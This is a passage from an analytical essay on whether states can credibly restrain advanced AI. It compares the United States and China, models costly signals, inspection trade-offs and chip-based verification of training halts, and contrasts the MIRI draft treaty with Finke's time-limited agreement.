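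Personalist rule is the best predictor of starting a nuclear weapons programme, but it did not prevent Gaddafi from stopping one. Park and Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev may be further examples of personalist rulers who showed restraint. All three faced strong pressure or received a good offer.

### The United States and China

If regime type explained restraint in AI, the United States and China would behave very differently, because they differ in almost every way that matters in the theories.

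| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Change of leaders | Competitive national elections every two years | No competitive national elections, and no limit on presidential terms since 2018 |
| Courts | Companies can sue the government and sometimes win | Courts answer to the Communist Party |
| Developers | Private companies that sometimes refuse government requests in public | Mostly private companies that rarely defy the party |
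| Official statements on risk | Dismissive in early 2025, more concerned by September 2026 | Warnings of unprecedented risks, alongside targets for rapid adoption |
| Leading models | Mostly closed | Many with open weights |

It isn't clear whether China is a personalist dictatorship. Way and Weeks class Mao as personalist but not Jiang Zemin. Xi Jinping has gathered more power than Jiang had, yet he governs through a large party and a professional bureaucracy. China already has nuclear weapons to deter an invasion, so a personalist ruler there would need a different motive for pursuing dangerous AI. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could do work that now requires loyal police and soldiers, which might appeal to any ruler who fears his own officers.

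Regime type does little to explain willingness to hold back dangerous AI, because the policies of democracies have changed much faster than their political systems. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how the G7, a group of seven large democracies, wrote a code of conduct in 2023 that included testing AI for biological threats. The G7's 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris in February 2025, but in September 2026 the same administration signed the White House Accord with AI companies.

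An election explains part of the first change, since Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office. But France had turned against strict rules in 2023, while Biden was still president. Kraus connects this with Mistral, a French AI company founded that year. One of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that the costs of complying with European law could kill the company. This supports the view that lobbies push democracies away from restraint.

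Voters have had some effect in favor of regulation. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. Congress considered blocking most state AI laws that summer, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

China's leaders have also warned about AI while pushing for its rapid adoption. In April 2025 Xi told the party leadership that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems. That August, China's government set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Both governments want the economic and military benefits, and each fears that the other will get them first. As with Park's South Korea, their circumstances probably explain their behavior better than their institutions do.

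Regime type matters more for a government's ability to impose a stop on companies, but less than one might expect. China has closed whole industries with little warning. In 2020 its regulators halted the share sale of the finance company Ant Group two days before it was due, and in 2021 the government banned most for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of AI service to the public, but the rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

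Even a powerful state can have trouble stopping people from using computers for a banned purpose. China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and researchers at Cambridge estimated that its share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to zero that July but was back above 20% by September, apparently because miners had started operating in secret. The data centres that train leading AI models would be much harder to hide.

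The United States can also act fast, as it did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the export controls it used did not stop Anthropic from training new models. An American company can challenge such an order in court, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, and the next president can withdraw it. A Chinese company has no comparable protection, so China could probably impose a broad halt more quickly and keep it in place against companies' wishes. It could also end the halt overnight, and no court or parliament would object.

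China would also have to stop its companies from publishing new open-weight models, and so give up some of the influence it gains when foreign companies build on them.

Democracies have their clearest advantage in proving to others that they have stopped. Employees of American AI companies sign petitions and talk to reporters, courts publish evidence, and Congress can investigate. A Senate inquiry exposed the CIA's secret store of biological agents, while Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector. A Chinese engineer who revealed a secret training run would take a much greater risk than an American one.

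Despite its openness, a democracy can hide a military AI project for long enough to matter, even if the secret eventually comes out. The United States built the first atomic bombs without telling the public or most of Congress, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. In 1985, many years after Sweden's nuclear weapons programme ended, a magazine reported that scientists had done more design work than parliament had allowed, though a government inquiry disputed the charge.

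Chinese developers are in one respect more open than American ones, because anyone can test their open-weight models without permission, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. But these tests cover only released models, and another government would need to know what a company is still training before agreeing to stop.

Even good evidence may not persuade a government that distrusts the other side's political system. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control* summarises a study in which Tobias Risse analysed votes on United Nations resolutions from 1994 to 2016. Democracies supported conventional arms control more than other states did, but they showed no general preference for nuclear arms control. They looked more favourably on nuclear proposals from other democracies than on those from dictatorships. Voting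 for a UN resolution requires little sacrifice, so these votes are weak evidence of what a state would give up. But if the pattern extends to AI, American leaders may doubt a Chinese proposal partly because it comes from China, and China would have to offer more proof than a democracy making the same promise.

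## Making restraint between states credible and checking it

A government can sincerely promise not to abuse a dangerous capability and still fail to convince its rivals, who have to consider what it will want and be able to do years later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a hard case in which the United States is about to develop AI that could overwhelm even nuclear-armed rivals. Nobody knows whether such AI is possible, but a rival that believed it was possible might attack first. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use such AI to threaten other countries' survival. A promise not to build the AI at all raises many of the same problems.

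### Why a sincere promise may not be believed

A promise of restraint made now has to bind the same state later, when it is much stronger. A state that breaks its word usually loses trade, allies and reputation, but one that can dominate the others has less to fear from them. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which governments and their aims change. Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum under Boris Yeltsin and invaded Ukraine under Vladimir Putin. Leaders who stay in office may also want more once they can get it.

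A government can try to make its promise believable with a costly signal, an act that would be too expensive for a government with worse intentions. The four kinds of costly signal differ in when the government pays and whether keeping the promise saves it money.

| Costly signal | When the government pays | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public vow that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
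| Sunk costs | Immediately, whatever it does later | A large investment in making AI systems obey agreed rules |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Years of further funding for the same work |
| Reducible costs | Immediately, but it recovers some of the cost by keeping the promise | Chips or money placed with another country |

Suppose the United States would lose 50 units of trade and reputation by breaking a promise to respect other countries' sovereignty. If it could gain only 20 by breaking the promise today, it would end up 30 worse off, so its rivals can believe the promise. If AI later raised the gain from dominating them to 500, it would end up 450 better off by breaking the promise. An aggressive government would therefore make the promise now and wait to break it until AI had raised the gain.

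In Patell and Guest's model, tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking a promise is at least as large as the gain from dominance, which is 500 here. With a penalty that large, an aggressive government would make the same promise as a peaceful one and keep it. Rivals could therefore rely on the promise, even though they could not tell from it which kind of government they faced.

Sunk and installment costs do not change what a government gains by breaking its word, so they could help only by revealing its intentions. Suppose that a preventive war would cost the United States 100. A peaceful government would pay up to 100 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 600 because it would also get the chance to gain 500. The aggressive government could match any payment a peaceful one would make, so paying would not show that a government is peaceful.

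Reducible costs are more promising because they work like a deposit. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could destroy the chips. But the deposit would have to be worth about as much as dominance, and a country strong enough to dominate might take the chips back by force.

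These examples assume a rival that is sure of the danger. A real rival would be unsure whether AI can bring such dominance, whether the United States will achieve it, and whether it would then abuse that dominance. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 40%, 60% and 50%, or 12% overall, and thinks that being overpowered would be ten times as bad as a war. It would attack, because the overall chance is above 10%. Lowering the last estimate to 40% would reduce the overall chance to 9.6% and prevent the attack.

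Modest measures could therefore be worthwhile, even though none would satisfy a rival that was certain of the threat. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes and first strikes, and writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow. Such steps could also alarm a rival, which might take them as a sign that a new weapon is close.

### Making the feared action impossible

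A foreclosure guarantee makes a feared action difficult or impossible, so rivals do not have to guess anyone's motives. For example, the United States could build only AI that cannot design new superweapons, or that refuses to do so whoever asks. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack. Such a weapon would have to detect attacks correctly even though its owner might fake one to unlock it and an enemy might try to hide a real one.

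AI models are currently a poor basis for guarantees of restraint between states. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its trained refusals, and a harmless model might help build a dangerous successor. A model that speeds up ordinary science could also contribute to a weapon that works without AI. A rival state would have to check that the models it knows about are safe and that there are no secret ones, which could require intrusive inspections across the country.

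### How inspection can expose secrets

Countries rarely let inspectors go anywhere they want, though this could in principle prevent secret cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the access needed to prove compliance can also help an enemy plan an attack. In their model, inspections must be intrusive enough to deter cheating, but not so intrusive that the inspecting side gains more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement. When no level of access meets both requirements, the two sides keep arming even though an agreement would save them both money.

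Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The most disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the agency that concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman think full inspections would have prevented the war if they had not endangered Saddam. That is uncertain, because he planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

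Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could count without inspections. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were. In the 1980s the United States demanded the right to inspect any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same terms at home, so the two countries settled for narrower inspections. American engineers devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones.

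The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. This suggests the problem is common, though it may not explain every failure to reach a deal, since a country that expects to win an arms race has another reason to refuse one.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the argument to AI. A large data centre is easy to see, but the same chips may serve a commercial chatbot, an intelligence agency and a weapons programme. An inspector who checks how the chips are used could also learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power and how its best company trains models. Daley wants monitoring systems that reveal only whether a training run broke the rules, and that let the inspected country see what the inspectors collected. The missile sensor met the first requirement, but nobody has shown that a system for data centres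 could withstand a hostile state.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that better technology, in this case small satellites and AI, does not necessarily make restraint easier to check. AI that can spot a banned training run in a data centre's records can also infer secrets from them, and a future model may infer more from the same records. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying reduces access, reduced access leaves more doubt, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access.

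How much doubt about compliance to accept is a political decision. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The test ban treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

### Checking a halt on training

Inspectors could check a halt by finding the chips, recording what they do, and showing that any unrecorded computing time is too little to train a banned model. Scher and Thiergart concluded in November 2024 that most of these methods needed years of development, but that physical access could often replace missing technology. The table draws mainly on their review.

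| Method | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Undeclared chips and closed military sites | Usable now, given access |
| Chips that report their location | Older chips, and chips whose secret key someone has extracted | Needs more secure chips |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Training methods that need little communication | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
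| Re-running a sample of computations | Work done on undeclared chips | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Chips without one, and successful tampering | Estimates range from under two years to several |
| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Small secret projects with loyal staff | Usable now |

**Locating chips.** Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. New advanced chips are fairly easy to track because few factories make them. Chips already sold, smuggled or installed at military sites are much harder to find.

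**Monitoring data centres.** A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million hours of chip time in a 30-day month. If it can account for only 95% of that time, 360,000 hours are unexplained. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, those hours are enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. This centre could complete a banned run in two months using only its unexplained hours.

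Inspectors could also restrict how chips communicate. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering questions sends out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still run a chatbot but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would work less well if developers learned to train models over slow connections, and Barnett notes that leading companies still publish research on how to do so.

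**Re-running computations.** To check a data centre's log, inspectors could pick entries at random and repeat those computations elsewhere. If 2% of the entries were false, repeating 100 of them would have an 87% chance of catching at least one. But the computations may contain a company's most valuable secrets, so both countries would have to trust the place where inspectors repeat them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

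A secure processor attached to each chip could avoid this by comparing the chip's memory with the declared work and reporting only whether they match. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Patell and Guest cite a later estimate of several years. In August 2026 Barnett described chip monitoring as still at an early stage and needing to advance beyond prototypes. He added that if no method satisfied a country's rivals, the country could switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm that they had no power. This would be easy to check, but the country would also lose the use of its existing AI.

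**Intelligence and whistleblowers.** Limits on chips do not stop researchers from finding ways to train models with less computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers how governments could check compliance with a ban on such research, but leaves open exactly what the ban should cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so interviewing them would be practical and a secret project's recruiting might be noticed. Interviews and whistleblowers would reveal less in a dictatorship, or once AI systems do most of the research.

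### How much time detection leaves

Discovering a violation helps only if other countries can still respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and one six months behind. If the second country secretly continued, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it had made most of its progress by learning from the leader and would have less to learn as it drew closer. If both countries kept adding chips during the pause, that time would fall to 8.6 months for cheating that began after one year and 5.7 months for cheating that began after two.

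In this model, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country. Cheating is worth 3.2 if it succeeds but only 1 if the other country finds out in time, because the race then resumes. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the time for detection shrinks, inspectors have to search more intensively to keep the chance at 32%. After 18.9 months, the necessary inspections cost more than a country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

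Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. A country that feared disaster from a single secret project would want a much higher chance of finding it than 32%. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though the original leader in the same example would still be first to build AI that outperforms top human experts. The general effect is more believable than the dates. If chips accumulate during a halt, inspectors have to detect cheating faster each year, so an agreement that also limited new chips would be easier to sustain.

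### Whether the chance to restrain AI is disappearing

Barnett argued in August 2026 that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide they want to. He considers a halt that limits the computing used for training, which works only while a dangerous model needs more chips than anyone can hide. He describes 15 ways that such a model could come to need fewer chips than that, or that a halt could become politically impossible.

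Chips are spreading to more countries, while better training methods reduce the number needed to train a given model. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. If that number fell threefold each year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, about 15 chips would be enough after eight years. If it fell sixtyfold each year, the fastest rate, fewer than 30 would be enough after two years. Once someone has trained such a model, inspectors must also watch the much smaller groups of chips that can run it, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

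Some of these changes can be reversed, as when a government that refused inspections later accepts them, but nobody can undo the discovery of a better training method. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These steps would be a small burden compared with a halt, and governments could decide later whether to halt.

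A weakness of the argument is that nobody can say when the opportunity will end. Barnett admits that there are no clear points of no return and concludes that governments should act early. But the same reasoning would have supported acting early in any recent year, so it cannot show how urgent the matter is now. A halt could also become more politically acceptable even as technology makes it harder to enforce. The Trump administration, for example, became more concerned about AI safety between 2025 and 2026.

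The opportunity for the kind of halt Barnett prefers may already be partly gone. He counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a catastrophic one. Anthropic says it has already met its own threshold for automated research. If its models come close to Barnett's definition, stopping large training runs would not be enough, and governments would also have to monitor how companies use existing models. Looser policies, such as making developers pay for harm, would be less affected because they do not depend on counting chips.

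### Two designs for a treaty

The draft treaty by Scher, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is meant to prevent superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a limit on computing similar to the treaty's but focuses on how an agreement should end.

| | MIRI draft | Finke's proposal |
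|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Training above 10²⁴ operations, research towards superintelligence, and more than 16 advanced chips in one place without monitoring | Training above an agreed amount of computing |
| Response to violations | Diplomacy and sanctions, then stronger measures to stop the project | Mainly damage to the violator's reputation |
| Withdrawal | Allowed, but the country gives up its right to AI infrastructure | Allowed in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice |
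| End | When superintelligence can be developed safely, possibly after decades | After five years, unless members agree on conditions for relaxing the limit or a two-year extension |

By 2025, some developers had already exceeded the MIRI draft's limit on training compute. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, used about four times the limit. The draft also requires approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but lets people keep using existing models and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

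Sixteen advanced chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 400 trillion operations a second each, they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but 60 such groups working together could reach that total in a month. The draft therefore also bans research into training across scattered chips. Under Finke's limit, developers could still improve their data and methods, so AI would continue to advance, though more slowly.

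**Responses to violations.** The version of the MIRI treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on superintelligence, allows pre-emptive action in self-defence (Article XII) and would deny chips that could lead to superintelligence to countries that refuse to join (Article I). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the treaty as a way to avoid war, because without inspections or a procedure for settling disputes, frightened countries might attack each other's AI projects. Iraq shows how inspections could go wrong. A country might close a military data centre to inspectors to protect ordinary secrets, and its rivals might take the refusal as proof of a banned project.

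Finke deliberately assumes weak penalties to test whether an agreement could work under poor conditions. Damage to a country's reputation is a form of tying hands, so it might deter a government from seeking a small advantage but not from seeking dominance.

According to the notes on withdrawal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a country that left the agreement would still face action if it resumed dangerous work. The notes cite North Korea, which the UN Security Council sanctioned for its 2006 nuclear test even though it had withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such terms would prevent a sudden race but might discourage countries from joining.

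Finke makes withdrawal easier so that members can respond if a country outside the agreement begins to catch up. The notice period is four months, which is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre so far, so members could leave in time. If no outsider could build advanced AI, Finke would drop the right to withdraw.

Finke reviewed earlier treaties on subjects from warships to the ozone layer and found none that would end when specified conditions showed its purpose had been achieved. Such conditions are hard to write for AI. A fixed date is easy to verify but unrelated to the danger, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Progress in safety research is a better guide to the danger, but members might never agree on whether there had been enough. Finke therefore suggests that a new organisation propose the conditions during the first five years.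 Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but doubt it would be long enough.

A longer halt gives members more time to change their minds. Because the MIRI draft lets them keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI, a country that openly broke the treaty could restart training quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if members destroyed their chips and the factories that make them.
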